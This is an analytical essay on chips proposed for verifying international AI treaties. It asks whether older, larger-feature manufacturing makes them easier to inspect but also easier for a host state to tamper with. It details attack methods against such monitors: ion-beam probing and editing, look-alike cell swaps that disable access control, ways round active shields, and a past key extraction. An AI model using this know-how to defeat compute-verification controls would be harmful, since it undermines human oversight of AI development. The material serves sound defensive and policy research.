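# Transistor size and physical tampering with AI treaty verification chips

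## The verification chip, its host and the argument about transistor size

A verification chip records or checks how the owners of AI hardware use it and reports the result to another party to an agreement. Researchers have proposed such chips for a possible treaty between rival powers that would limit the training or deployment of large AI models, so that each side could check the other's compliance. The chip would work inside a data centre of the monitored state (the host) and report to the verifier, which could be another state or an international body. The verifier needs to know that the chip's reports are true, and the host that the chip does not leak secrets. One way to assure both sides is to build the chip with an older manufacturing process, which factories in many countries can run and which makes larger transistors and wires that are easier to examine under a microscope. For similar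 reasons, arms-control researchers built a warhead-verification prototype around the Apple IIe, a home computer of the 1980s.

The objection is that large features may help the host as much as the inspector. The host state keeps the chip in its own building for years and can use any laboratory it can pay for to work on it. If wires that are easy for an inspector to see are also easy for a technician to touch or cut, then large features make the chip easier to check on delivery but also easier to tamper with afterwards.

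Proposals differ in how much they would rely on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three depend on hardware (security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use) and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services). According to the paper, states will probably be able to get round the hardware layers until research on them has advanced substantially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise assumes that attempts at subversion come from well-resourced states, and suggests that readers picture the United States and China checking each other. Unlike most commercial chips, such as those in bank cards, which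 have to withstand thieves, a verification chip would have to withstand a government that owns the building and employs everyone in it.

### A module in a data centre

Suppose each rack in a host state's data centre holds a module, a small circuit board with a verification chip at its centre. The module observes the data passing between the rack's AI processors and records when each workload ran, how many processors it used and how many operations it performed. It signs each record before sending it to the verifier.

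The closest published model is the guarantee processor described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Petrie and Aarne propose attaching this small checking processor and a protective enclosure to AI hardware. The processor would check workloads locally and issue only a signed certificate that a workload met the agreed rule, so the developer's code and data need not leave the device. They also suggest publishing the processor's design, which would let outsiders analyse it and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

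Each chip signs records with a device key, a secret number unique to that chip. A register holds the matching public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the secret one. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed a record and that nobody has altered it since. *ZTEE*, a November 2024 post on chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency infrastructure company Flashbots, describes the process for commercial secure processors. When switched on, the chip examines its low-level software and signs a report about it with the device key. An attestation service then checks the signature against its register. This shows the verifier that the holder of the key signed the record, but the verifier has to assume that the holder is still the original chip in its original state.

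The module is useful to the verifier only while three things stay intact, one of which is the device key. A host that obtains a copy of the key can sign any record it likes on an ordinary computer. Petrie and Aarne list false claims made with a stolen key among the dangers their design must exclude. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security issue in a related scheme, in which AI chips report their own location.

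Another is the chip's logic, the circuits and stored software that determine what it records and when it signs. A chip with altered logic can sign false records with a genuine key.

The host may also be able to make the chip's reports false without opening the package, by feeding the module false data, and the size of the chip's transistors makes no difference to this kind of deception. Petrie and Aarne see this risk in devices added to existing servers. A sophisticated actor might falsify memory readings that travel through several other components before reaching the module, and a module off the main data path is easier to deceive than one the data must pass through.

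Some designs try to avoid the need for a jointly trusted chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway at the edge of a data centre where passive optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so no single processor needs the trust of both sides. They chose this design because mutual trust in any one component is hard to establish, and they cite *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), whose survey found that no single technique for verifying a chip's manufacture gives sufficient protection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also avoids mutually trusted chips and deep inspection of silicon, but it requires guards, access controls and checks on the wiring. The argument about transistor size is relevant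 to schemes that leave a jointly trusted chip in the host's hands.

### How a chip is built, and what a node is

A chip begins as part of a silicon wafer. The factory etches transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the surface and then deposits a dense network of metal above them, in layers separated by insulating material. The paper *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) distinguishes wires, which run horizontally within a layer, from vias, the small vertical plugs that connect one layer to the next. A bit of the device key moving between two parts of the chip therefore travels up from a transistor through vias, along one or more wires and back down. The finished silicon goes into a package, which protects it and connects it to the circuit board. Anyone who wants to reach a wire from the front has to get through the package and any metal above the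 wire. The other way in is from the back, through the silicon.

Designers write the chip's behaviour as code. Software converts the code into a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, a stack of drawings that the factory prints layer by layer. Drawing the layout requires the factory's process design kit, a library of building blocks that fits only one manufacturing process.

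A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named by a length such as 130 nm or 28 nm (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The term "mature node" covers roughly 28 nm and larger. The length used to refer to a specific dimension. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2013) labels generations by F, the half-pitch of memory chips. Pitch is the width of a line plus the gap beside it in a regular row of lines, and it is a better guide than the node's name to the dimensions a microscope or probe will encounter. As a rule of thumb, the same overview puts the pitch of the lowest metal layer, where it contacts the transistors, at about 4F.

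Figures for particular nodes are surprisingly hard to find. *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) models a 28 nm chip with eight metal layers and a 125 nm pitch for its longer connections. For the leading edge, *PROBE3.0* (2023) describes a predictive 3 nm process, which researchers built as a stand-in for a commercial one. Flashbots gives pitches for the 2 nm generation in a footnote.

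| Name of node | Wire pitch | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | about 520 nm | the 4F rule |
| 28 nm | about 112 nm; 125 nm for longer connections | the 4F rule; a design model |
| 3 nm | 24–30 nm in the lowest layers, 64 nm in the middle, 720 nm at the top | a predictive research process |
| 2 nm | 20 nm | Flashbots' footnote |

The value for 130 nm is the least certain of these, since it stretches a rough rule over a long range, and a given factory's wires could be considerably closer together. The table is useful only for orders of magnitude, but it still shows how poorly process names match physical sizes, since nothing in the 2 nm row measures 2 nm. From the top row to the bottom, the number in the name shrinks by a factor of 65, while the finest wire pitch shrinks by a factor of about 26. The spacing between transistor gates is 45 nm in both the predictive 3 nm process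 and Flashbots' figure for 2 nm.

It also shows that "mature" covers a wide range of chips. By these estimates, the wires of a 130 nm chip are four to five times as far apart as those of a 28 nm chip, which are about four to six times as far apart as the finest wires on leading-edge chips. A successful attack on a 130 nm chip is therefore only weak evidence about a 28 nm one.

Wires within a single chip also differ in size. The top layers of the predictive 3 nm process have a pitch of 720 nm, which is coarser than the estimated pitch of the lowest layer in a 130 nm process. Designers commonly reserve high layers for power and clock signals. In the 28 nm model, for example, the third to sixth layers carry the ordinary wiring and the top two carry power and clock. But a sensitive signal routed along a high layer would give an attacker a large target even on the most advanced chip. Transistor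 size is therefore only a rough guide to what matters to someone with a probe, which is the width and depth of the wire that carries the secret.

### Four properties that usually come together

A treaty chip on a mature node would probably have large features, few wiring layers, a published design and many manufacturers able to produce it. Only the large features follow directly from the choice of node, but people can easily credit or blame "old chips" for the effects of all four.

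The number of wiring layers tends to rise as features shrink. The 28 nm model has eight metal layers and the predictive 3 nm process has fourteen, while a 130 nm chip usually has fewer than eight. With fewer layers, an inspector has less to strip away and photograph, but an attacker also has less metal to get through to reach a buried wire. Designers can, to some extent, choose the number of layers.

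Whether the design can be published depends mostly on contracts. Factories share their process design kits under confidentiality agreements that also cover any layout drawn with them, so a designer who wants to publish everything down to the transistors needs a factory that has opened its kit. As of late 2024, according to Flashbots, the most advanced open kit was for a 130 nm process. Flashbots estimates that a chip made at 130 nm can cost twenty times as much as the same chip made at 28 nm and be five to ten times worse in power or speed. It also thought it realistic that some factories would open kits for nodes around 28 nm within two years. Designers can already publish part of a design at smaller nodes, and projects such as OpenTitan release much of a security chip's design while keeping the final layout closed. An attacker can use a published layout to locate the wires that carry the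 key, and the layout would be just as useful for this at 3 nm. With a closed design at 130 nm, the attacker would first have to reconstruct the layout by delayering, which means removing the layers of a sample chip one at a time and photographing each.

The more manufacturers there are, the easier it is for each party to obtain chips from a source it trusts. Petrie and Aarne suggest also running processors from different makers side by side, so that differing results would reveal a faulty one. However, a host state with its own mature-node factories could also manufacture a lookalike.

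These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If publication exposes the key, a smaller node will not fix the problem. If the critical wires have too little metal above them, a designer may be able to add more without changing node. The distinctions also matter because the host can attack in several ways, and each kind of attack depends on the four properties differently.

Probing, or microprobing, means making electrical contact with a wire inside the chip to read or drive its signal. Editing means cutting or joining wires in a finished chip, usually with a focused ion beam, which removes and deposits material at nanometre scale. Fault injection means disturbing a running chip with light, voltage or an electromagnetic pulse so that it makes an error, such as accepting software it should have refused. Cloning means copying the device key and enough of the chip's behaviour to produce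 a second device that the verifier cannot tell from the first.

Large features plausibly help an attacker probe and edit the chip. They less obviously help with fault injection, which may not require contact with any individual wire. Cloning the chip depends on obtaining the key by some other means.

### The argument in four premises

Flashbots writes that packing a chip's features more tightly makes several kinds of physical attack far more difficult, such as probing and reading secrets from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. But smaller features also make it harder to defend against hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a chip during design or manufacture, because imaging techniques have limited precision. Flashbots infers that there may be a point beyond which smaller nodes would no longer be desirable, even if their design kits were open.

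The setting is close to that of a treaty, since Flashbots also does not assume that the machine's operator is honest. But the passage is weak evidence because it is only a few sentences in a long post about supply chains, with no measurements for either half of the claim and no discussion of how editing or fault injection changes with density. It is best read as a hypothesis from people who know the field.

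Applied to a treaty, the full argument needs more than the trade-off. It has four premises:

1. Larger features make a verification chip easier to inspect.
2. Larger features also make it easier to tamper with.
3. The effort that this saves matters to a state.
4. The state can tamper without the verifier finding out.

If all four are true, treaty hardware on mature nodes gives the host a cheap way to defeat the treaty.

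The claim about tampering compares old chips with newer ones. Establishing it requires showing that an attack that reads a secret out of an old chip costs more, or fails, on a newer chip that does the same job with the same protections. The claim could easily be true for probing but false for fault injection.

The saving matters little to an attacker with a large budget unless the attack has to be repeated. Flashbots treats a system as insecure once the reward for an attack approaches its cost, and gives as typical costs hundreds of thousands of dollars for a precise electron microscope and several months of expert labour. Sums of that order may deter a criminal, but they are small next to the cost of a frontier AI programme, so a state that could afford the attack at either node gains little from the cheaper version. Baker and colleagues are concerned with AI projects that use thousands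 of chips for several months, which in the running example could mean a great many modules. If the host must attack each module afresh (a per-device break), the saving on each one adds up. A system-wide break has to succeed only once to defeat every module, so its price hardly matters to a state.

Whether tampering can be detected may matter more than how much it costs. Engineers distinguish tamper resistance, which makes interference hard, from tamper evidence, which makes it visible afterwards, and tamper response, which erases the chip's secrets when it senses an intrusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) relies on tamper response. An attempt to breach the enclosure would wipe the private key that the chip uses to sign its claims. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient if the purpose is only to verify past use and nobody could tamper with a large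 number of devices unnoticed. On that view, a cheap attack does not help the host if it leaves marks that the verifier will see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes testing every guarantee processor independently and sending chips to randomly chosen test facilities. This guards against bad chips leaving the production line, but not against tampering by the host years later.

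The claim about inspection explains why a verifier would accept a chip with large features. It has no bearing on whether the host could break into one. If larger features help inspectors only a little, the benefit doesn't justify the risk, and the verifier should choose a smaller node. If they help a great deal, a chip that is somewhat easier to attack may still be the better choice, because a Trojan in the design would be in every module from the first day, while a host with a probe may have to attack the modules one by one.

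## How transistor size affects inspection

To check that a verification chip does only what it should, an inspector has to compare the finished silicon with the layout the factory was supposed to print, and then compare that layout with the behaviour the parties agreed on. The second comparison is needed because a backdoor drawn into the layout would also appear in the silicon, so the first would not reveal it. Baker and colleagues make the same division and consider both steps demanding, because under a treaty the verifier may have no reason to trust the chip's designer, let alone the factory. Feature size mainly affects the first comparison, while the difficulty of the second depends more on how much circuitry the chip contains.

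### From silicon to layout

Inspectors recover a chip's layout by delayering it. According to an article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis, a technician removes the layers in turn, from the metal and vias down to the transistors, and a microscope photographs each layer tile by tile. Software stitches the tiles into one picture of the layer, and other software converts the shapes in each picture into polygons like those in the original drawings. Subtracting one set of polygons from the other leaves the differences. In the article's example, the differences were fill shapes that the factory had added, so even an unsabotaged chip may not match its drawings exactly.

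The size of a chip's features determines which microscope can inspect it. Visible-light microscopes cannot resolve details smaller than about 200 nm, so they cannot image the finest wires on most mature-node chips. A scanning electron microscope can resolve details smaller than a nanometre, but it builds its image one pixel at a time, so imaging time grows with the number of pixels.

The article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis compares scanning one square millimetre of a single layer on a 130 nm chip and on a 14 nm chip. The 130 nm layer needs pixels about 25 nm wide, or 1.6 billion pixels in total. If the beam rests on each pixel for 2 microseconds, the scan takes a little under an hour and produces 1.6 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. The 14 nm layer needs pixels 1 nm wide, or a trillion in total, which take 23 days to scan and produce a terabyte. Based on pixel count alone, the newer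 layer takes 625 times as long. The article gives higher totals of 8 hours and 4.9 gigabytes for the older chip and 29 days and 1.25 terabytes for the newer one, but the totals for the older chip do not follow from the stated pixel size and scanning speed.

This overstates the disadvantage of smaller transistors for a treaty chip, because a circuit that fills a square millimetre at 130 nm would take up only a small part of that area at 14 nm. A fairer comparison would use the time needed to inspect a given amount of circuitry, and an experiment on real chips provides some figures.

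### Forty altered cells among 3.4 million

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos et al., 2023) tested how well inspectors could find hardware Trojans on four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Designers assemble digital chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform one simple logical function, and fill the gaps with filler cells that do nothing. A red team arranged for each chip to differ from its design file in ten randomly chosen places. In each place, the chip had a working cell where the file had either a filler or a different working cell. The changes affected 40 of the 3,410,580 cells across the four chips.

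A blue team then had to find the changes. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are, with an electron microscope. Its software looked for added cells by searching for vias, which appear as bright dots, in places that should have held only filler. It looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the cell type named in the design file.

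| Node | Cells | Area examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

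The table uses the counts of added and replaced cells from the team's results. An earlier slide in the same presentation has the two counts swapped.

The blue team found all 30 alterations on the three older chips but missed three of the ten on the 28 nm chip. This supports the premise that larger features make inspection easier, though three misses on one chip are limited evidence. The 28 nm chip also produced the most false alarms, but this is weaker evidence because it had the most cells, and its rate of about 2.5 per 10,000 cells was slightly lower than the 90 nm chip's 3 per 10,000. Dust and debris caused about 160 of the 517 false alarms. An analyst can check a few hundred suspect sites by eye, so a false alarm is a much smaller problem for the verifier than a miss.

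The microscope spent less time per cell on the chip with smaller features. The 28 nm chip took a little over twice as long per square millimetre as the 90 nm chip, but each cell took up about a seventh of the area, so the time per cell fell from 0.27 seconds to 0.09. The team may have used different microscope settings for each chip, and it photographed only the bottom layer, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above. Even so, a state could easily spare the day or two of microscope time needed for more than a million cells.

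### Alterations that leave no visible trace

The red team chose its alterations at random, whereas a saboteur would choose replacements that look like the originals. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to count these look-alikes and to find out whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images or from the cells themselves. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples to average out the noise and recorded the positions of the vias. They then scored how closely the via patterns matched in every pair of equally wide cells with different functions, with 1 meaning a complete match.

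Their improved software found all the alterations in the original test, including the three that the blue team had missed, so those misses were due to the method of analysis and not a physical limit. But they also found pairs of cells that no analysis of these images could reliably tell apart. The 28 nm library had five pairs with a similarity score of 1. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes it on unchanged, but some buffers and inverters have the same pattern of vias when viewed from behind.

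Swapping a few such cells can defeat a processor's access controls. Dorschel and colleagues drew up layouts of Ibex, an openly published processor core, and replaced two cells in the 28 nm version and three in the 65 nm version. With these changes, the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected resources always grants access. On a verification chip, the same kind of change could let unapproved software run or expose the device key. The team simulated the altered processor but did not manufacture it, and based their claim that an inspector would not notice the swaps on existing images of the cells.

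The 28 nm library is clearly the worst of the four, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to size because there is only one library per node. The number of perfect matches doesn't rise steadily as features shrink, and the data don't cover nodes smaller than 28 nm. Instead of using larger transistors, anyone with the library can identify the look-alikes in advance and design the chip without them. According to Dorschel and colleagues, this has little effect on area or speed. The designer would have to leave out both members of each pair, because a saboteur at the factory can use the whole library.

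Changes to dopants are harder to rule out this way. Dopants are impurities that the factory adds to silicon to control how it conducts, and changing them can alter what a transistor does without altering any shape in the layout. The change may therefore not show in ordinary images, however large the transistor is. Dorschel and colleagues say some electron-microscope techniques do make differences in doping visible, but they expect that getting images of uniform quality across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, citing earlier work suggesting that delayering only selected parts of a chip may reveal even analogue Trojans, which exploit a circuit's electrical behaviour instead of its logic.

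### The 6502 and two reasons to trust it

A chip that matches its layout perfectly can still contain a backdoor if the layout itself has one. Engineers can reconstruct the list of logic gates from the pictures and test it against the agreed design, but the formal methods for doing so become less practical as designs grow. They can also rerun the design software to check whether it produces the same layout. However, Baker and colleagues point out that the software may give a different result each time, and that running it for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

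Arms-control researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using a chip simple enough to understand completely. When inspectors check that an object is a nuclear warhead, its radiation could reveal how the weapon is built, so they need a device that measures the radiation and reports only pass or fail. Both the host and the inspector have to trust this device, as with a verification chip. For some thirty years, nobody had produced one that satisfied both. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an Apple IIe prototype that runs on a 6502 processor, a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors, made in 8-micron (8,000 nm) technology. In tests with radioactive calibration sources, the prototype recorded spectra essentially as good as those from a modern instrument and could detect subtle differences between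 sources in two to three minutes.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting such old hardware. First, a processor thousands or millions of times less capable than a modern one is simple enough to leave very little room for hidden software. Hobbyists and researchers have also worked out the complete circuit of the 6502 from photographs and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Second, the hardware dates from the 1970s, when nobody could have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection system that had not yet been designed.

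Using a mature node would not automatically give a new verification chip the advantages of simplicity or age. Simplicity depends on the number of transistors, and a designer could make a chip with 4,237 of them at 28 nm. Large features do make simplicity easier for outsiders to check, because 8-micron structures are about forty times larger than the smallest details visible light can resolve, so people can photograph them without an electron microscope. That advantage is largely gone at 130 nm. The argument from age does not apply to a newly made chip, because its manufacturer would know exactly what it was for. It would not apply even to a new 6502, which is still in production.

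An AI verification chip would also have to handle much more data than Kütt and Glaser's prototype. The prototype takes about 50 microseconds to process each pulse from its detector and keeps one byte of the result, so it records at most 20 kilobytes a second. Baker and colleagues estimate that a device would have to monitor around 100 gigabytes of traffic a second between AI servers, about five million times as much. A chip that can keep up with that traffic will be far more complicated than a 6502. Its designers can at most keep the part that holds the device key and signs the records small and separate, so that inspectors have less to check thoroughly.

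### X-rays and infrared light

Delayering destroys the chip, so the verifier can never install the one it examined. X-rays can image the inside of a chip without taking it apart, and researchers have already used them on features much smaller than those of a mature node. In *The Naked Chip* (2022), Levi and Aeppli, who helped develop the technique, describe imaging chips at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. They first scanned a tiny pillar cut from a 22 nm Intel processor. Later they avoided cutting by tilting whole chips in the beam, and used this method on a 16 nm chip. As a test, they put a small flaw into the design file, and the mismatch with the X-ray image was obvious.

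At present the method is slow. Scanning a square 0.3 mm on a side took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nm, which is too coarse to show fine wiring. At 19 nm, an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours. If that area was square, a square millimetre would take 625 such scans, or more than four years. Levi and Aeppli expect brighter X-ray sources and better optics to increase the useful radiation by a factor of up to 10,000, though they have an interest in the technique's success. Resolution has since improved. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) reports a record resolution of 4 nm and much faster scanning. *BeST* (2026) describes a reconstruction of part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller in steps of 8.8 nm, though the researchers first had to thin the chip from the back.

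Few states have a synchrotron, and fewer would accept results from a rival's. A laboratory instrument would suit a treaty better, and large features do make chips easier to inspect with one. At the US standards institute NIST, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, built an X-ray scanner into a modified electron microscope and used it on a 130 nm chip. In just over ten hours it imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres at a resolution of 75–80 nm, enough to make out wiring 160 nm wide. They estimate that two hours would have given comparable images. Based on the rough wire-pitch figures given earlier, the finest wires on a 28 nm chip are about 55–60 nm wide, too narrow to make out at that resolution.

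Even at 130 nm, the instrument is far from replacing delayering. The scan covered a few hundred square micrometres of chip, so a square millimetre would need roughly three or four thousand scans, which would take most of a year at two hours each. Fonseca and colleagues also had to thin the sample to about 12 micrometres, so the chip could not have gone back into service. They say the semiconductor industry still has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging in its own laboratories at resolutions below 500 nm.

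Infrared imaging is a cheaper way to look inside a chip. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an inspector can view the transistor layer through the back of an intact chip. But infrared light has a longer wavelength than visible light, so it shows less detail with comparable optics. Dorschel and colleagues mention infrared imaging as a way to check every chip, in theory, but set it aside because of its limited resolution. It could plausibly show whether the large blocks of a chip are in the right places, but not whether someone has swapped an inverter for a buffer at 28 nm.

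### Sampling, and paying for speed

With current equipment the verifier would therefore have to delayer a random sample of chips and rely on the rest being the same. The sample size needed depends on what share of the chips carry the Trojan. One chip is enough if they all do, but if only one in a hundred does, the verifier must examine about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered chip, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This assumes that the inspectors recognise the alteration when they see it. At 36 hours per chip, the time Puschner and colleagues needed at 28 nm, one microscope would take about fifteen months to examine 300 chips.

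Baker and colleagues propose dividing up the work. Inspectors could strip several copies of a chip down to different layers and photograph all the layers at once. They could also examine several chips in parallel, or use instruments with many electron beams. Machines that write patterns for chip factories already have up to 260,000 beams. Scanning only the security module would save further time. Every method except this narrower scan adds cost, because it requires more equipment or destroys more chips. Ten microscopes would cut the fifteen months to about six weeks and, at the price Flashbots gives, would cost a few million dollars. If a host state would spend that much to attack a chip, a rival state would probably spend it to inspect one.

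A wealthy state can inspect chips in parallel, so it has much less need for large features, at least down to 28 nm. Spending more would not help it distinguish cells or dopants that look alike. Large features remain useful to poorer parties to a treaty, which could then inspect the chips themselves instead of relying on someone else's laboratory.

A sample inspected by one party may not convince the others. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes about secure processors for cryptocurrency systems, rejects the idea that a buyer can simply purchase extra chips and test them, since the manufacturer and the operator may be working together and several other parties also need to be convinced. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral verification authorities and ways for manufacturers to share data without exposing trade secrets. They also recommend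 matching the level of assurance to how critical a chip is. By that standard, verification chips would get the most thorough inspection available, and a treaty would need far fewer of them than the number of ordinary chips the world produces.

### The same instruments in other hands

Most of the equipment that makes inspection possible is also useful to an attacker. An earlier article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis discusses reverse engineering as both a way to verify chips and a threat to them, and refers to electrical probing as "inspection/attack". An attacker can use a focused ion beam to edit wires or open a site for a probe. The same tool can delayer a small area under an electron microscope for inspection, though more slowly than polishing or etching. Faster and more automatic microscopes, which according to the article should save inspectors a great deal of time, would also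 save time for the host's engineers.

The host's job is harder than the inspector's, however. An inspector can destroy the sampled chip, because it is not needed once the pictures are complete. The host can also take apart as many spare chips as it can get, but it must eventually tamper with one that has to keep running afterwards, with its device key intact, and send reports that the verifier will accept.

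## Reaching and rewiring single wires

The host can read the device key, however strong the cryptography, by probing the wires that carry it from the chip's permanent memory to the circuit that signs the records. It may also be able to disconnect an alarm or change what the chip records by editing wires. Both attacks require reaching the right wire without breaking anything the chip needs. Feature size matters because it affects the space between the wires above the target.

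### The width of a hole

A focused ion beam removes material by firing charged atoms at it, usually gallium. The hole is roughly a cone, widest at the surface. Engineers rate the instrument by its aspect ratio, the depth of the hole divided by its diameter, so a deeper target needs a wider hole:

width of the hole ≈ depth of the target ÷ aspect ratio

If the key travels along a wire 4 micrometres (µm) below the surface and the beam has an aspect ratio of 8, the hole will be about 0.5 µm wide at the top. Whether it can avoid the wires above depends on their spacing. *A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks* models a protective layer of wires 2 µm wide with gaps of 2 µm. The hole would pass through one of these gaps with 0.75 µm to spare on either side. By contrast, *Via1 and metal-2 layout design rules* gives a minimum gap of 0.22 µm for the second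 metal layer of a generic 130 nm process. If wires that close together covered the chip, the same hole would cut into the wires on both sides. To fit through the gap, the hole would need an aspect ratio of at least 18.

A real hole also needs clearance. In *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Anti-probing Solutions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues allow 0.11 µm on each side of a hole this size, which raises the required gap to 0.72 µm. The operator must then fill the hole with metal to bring a contact up to the surface, and ion beams achieve a much lower aspect ratio when depositing material than when removing it.

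However, a damaged wire may still work. If the wires in the narrow example are as wide as the gaps, a 0.5 µm hole would leave about 0.08 µm of the wire on each side. Shi and colleagues assume that an alarm responds only to a complete break, and calculate that a hole can be about three wire-widths across before it severs a wire. Wang and colleagues consider this too generous to the attacker, since a very thin remnant may not carry the signal properly. The true limit for a given chip is between the two calculations.

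### Laser cutters, ion beams and a chip broken in 2010

On chips with features larger than 0.35 µm, an attacker can use a laser cutter to remove the material above a wire. On chips with smaller features, attackers usually use an ion beam. Wang and colleagues take this threshold from *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), a workshop talk that describes invasive attacks as expensive but able to extract almost anything.

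The host would need an ion beam to reach and rewire single wires at any node from 130 nm to 28 nm, so choosing between these nodes does not change the class of equipment required. The 6502 in the warhead-verification prototype has 8 µm structures, far above the size at which an ion beam becomes necessary. The processor that inspectors can most easily photograph is therefore also one that a host could open with much simpler tools.

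The best-known break of a commercial security chip was of a chip just below the threshold. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran the chip-security company Flylogic Engineering, announced that he had broken a chip from Infineon's SLE 66PE family. Computer makers used these chips as Trusted Platform Modules, which guard a computer's encryption keys. According to Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010), he worked for six months with an ion-beam workstation and optical and electron microscopes, and the reverse engineering would have cost about $200,000 commercially. He gained access to the data bus, the wires that carry data to and from the processor core, and said he could read every key and secret on the chip. Once he had worked out the technique, he could reach the data on another chip of the same kind in six or seven hours.

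CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* also gives six months, but *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) gives about nine, and the accounts name different chip models. Infineon's product sheet for the *SLE 66CLX800PE(M) Family* (2009) lists a 0.22 µm (220 nm) process. Tarnovsky's target was probably made at that node, but the figure might apply only to a close relative of the chip.

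Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible and considered the risk manageable. CBS News quotes its vice president as saying "you are just attacking one computer". Attacking a verification chip with its own device key would also compromise only that chip, but the host would need the six months only once, and then six or seven hours for each further module. In this case, one skilled person without state backing defeated a commercial security chip at around 220 nm. Without a matching attempt on a smaller node, we can't tell how much the feature size helped him.

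### Why the top layers stay coarse

The wires nearest the surface are coarse even in the predictive 3 nm process described earlier, because they distribute power over the whole chip and carry signals over long distances, and wide, thick wires have less resistance than fine ones. Power delivered from the front of a 3 nm chip has to pass down through 15 or more metal layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries*. Printing fine patterns also requires more expensive lithography, so factories have little reason to use it for wires that work better wide.

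The 32 nm design library in Wang and colleagues' framework, for example, has a minimum pitch of 608 nm on the sixth metal layer, 1,216 nm on the seventh and eighth, and 2,432 nm on the ninth, which is the top layer. Wires on the top layer can be as narrow as 160 nm, which leaves gaps of almost 2.3 µm between them. The 0.5 µm hole would pass through such a gap as easily as through the coarse wiring of a much older chip.

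### Active shields

The coarseness of the top layer is awkward for designers because they usually put an active shield there, a mesh of wires that carries a changing pattern of signals. The chip compares the signals that arrive with a copy sent through a lower layer. If someone has cut a shield wire, the two do not match, and the chip raises an alarm and erases its secrets.

Shi and colleagues simulated a shield on the layout of the OpenSPARC T1 processor core, drawn with a 32 nm library. The shield wires were 2 µm wide and 2 µm apart, the minimum for the top layer. They examined 128 long wires of the kind that carry data across a chip. Against a beam with an aspect ratio of 5, the shield gave no protection to 1.5 per cent of the wire segments. The unprotected share rose to 19.5 per cent at a ratio of 7, 46 per cent at 8 and 100 per cent at 9. Even at a ratio of 5, the shield reduced the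 area an attacker could reach by only about a tenth.

If the gaps are too narrow, an attacker with a coarser beam can lay a detour around part of a shield wire, so the signal still arrives after that part is removed. A shield of parallel wires requires many more detours than a single wire snaking back and forth over the chip, which requires few. Wang and colleagues estimate that uncovering all the wires that carry an encryption key would take 93 mm of new wiring under a one-layer shield of parallel wires, and 279 mm under two layers that cross at right angles. For a data bus, the totals are 1,739 mm and 5,217 mm. Uncovering only a few wires would take much less work.

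By these estimates, the key wires are hard to reach through gaps in the shield because they are short and lie low in the chip. But they occupy so little area that an attacker can uncover them with comparatively few detours. The data bus is easier to reach through gaps but takes more detours to uncover. Since the key normally travels over a bus at some point, protecting only the key's own wires is not enough.

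The attacker can also leave the mesh alone and edit the circuit that controls it or acts on its alarm. Smaller gaps between the mesh wires do not prevent this if the attacker can reach that circuit by another route.

Some protective circuits measure electrical properties instead of comparing signals. A probe attempt detector, for example, detects the small extra capacitance that a metal probe adds to a sensitive wire, whether the probe comes from the front or the back. Such measurements become less reliable as features shrink, because random manufacturing differences have a larger effect. An older node therefore helps the defender here. But the detector protects only the wires it is connected to. *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits*, a 2017 review by Wang, Forte and colleagues, points out that an attacker may be able to work out a protected signal from related signals on unprotected wires.

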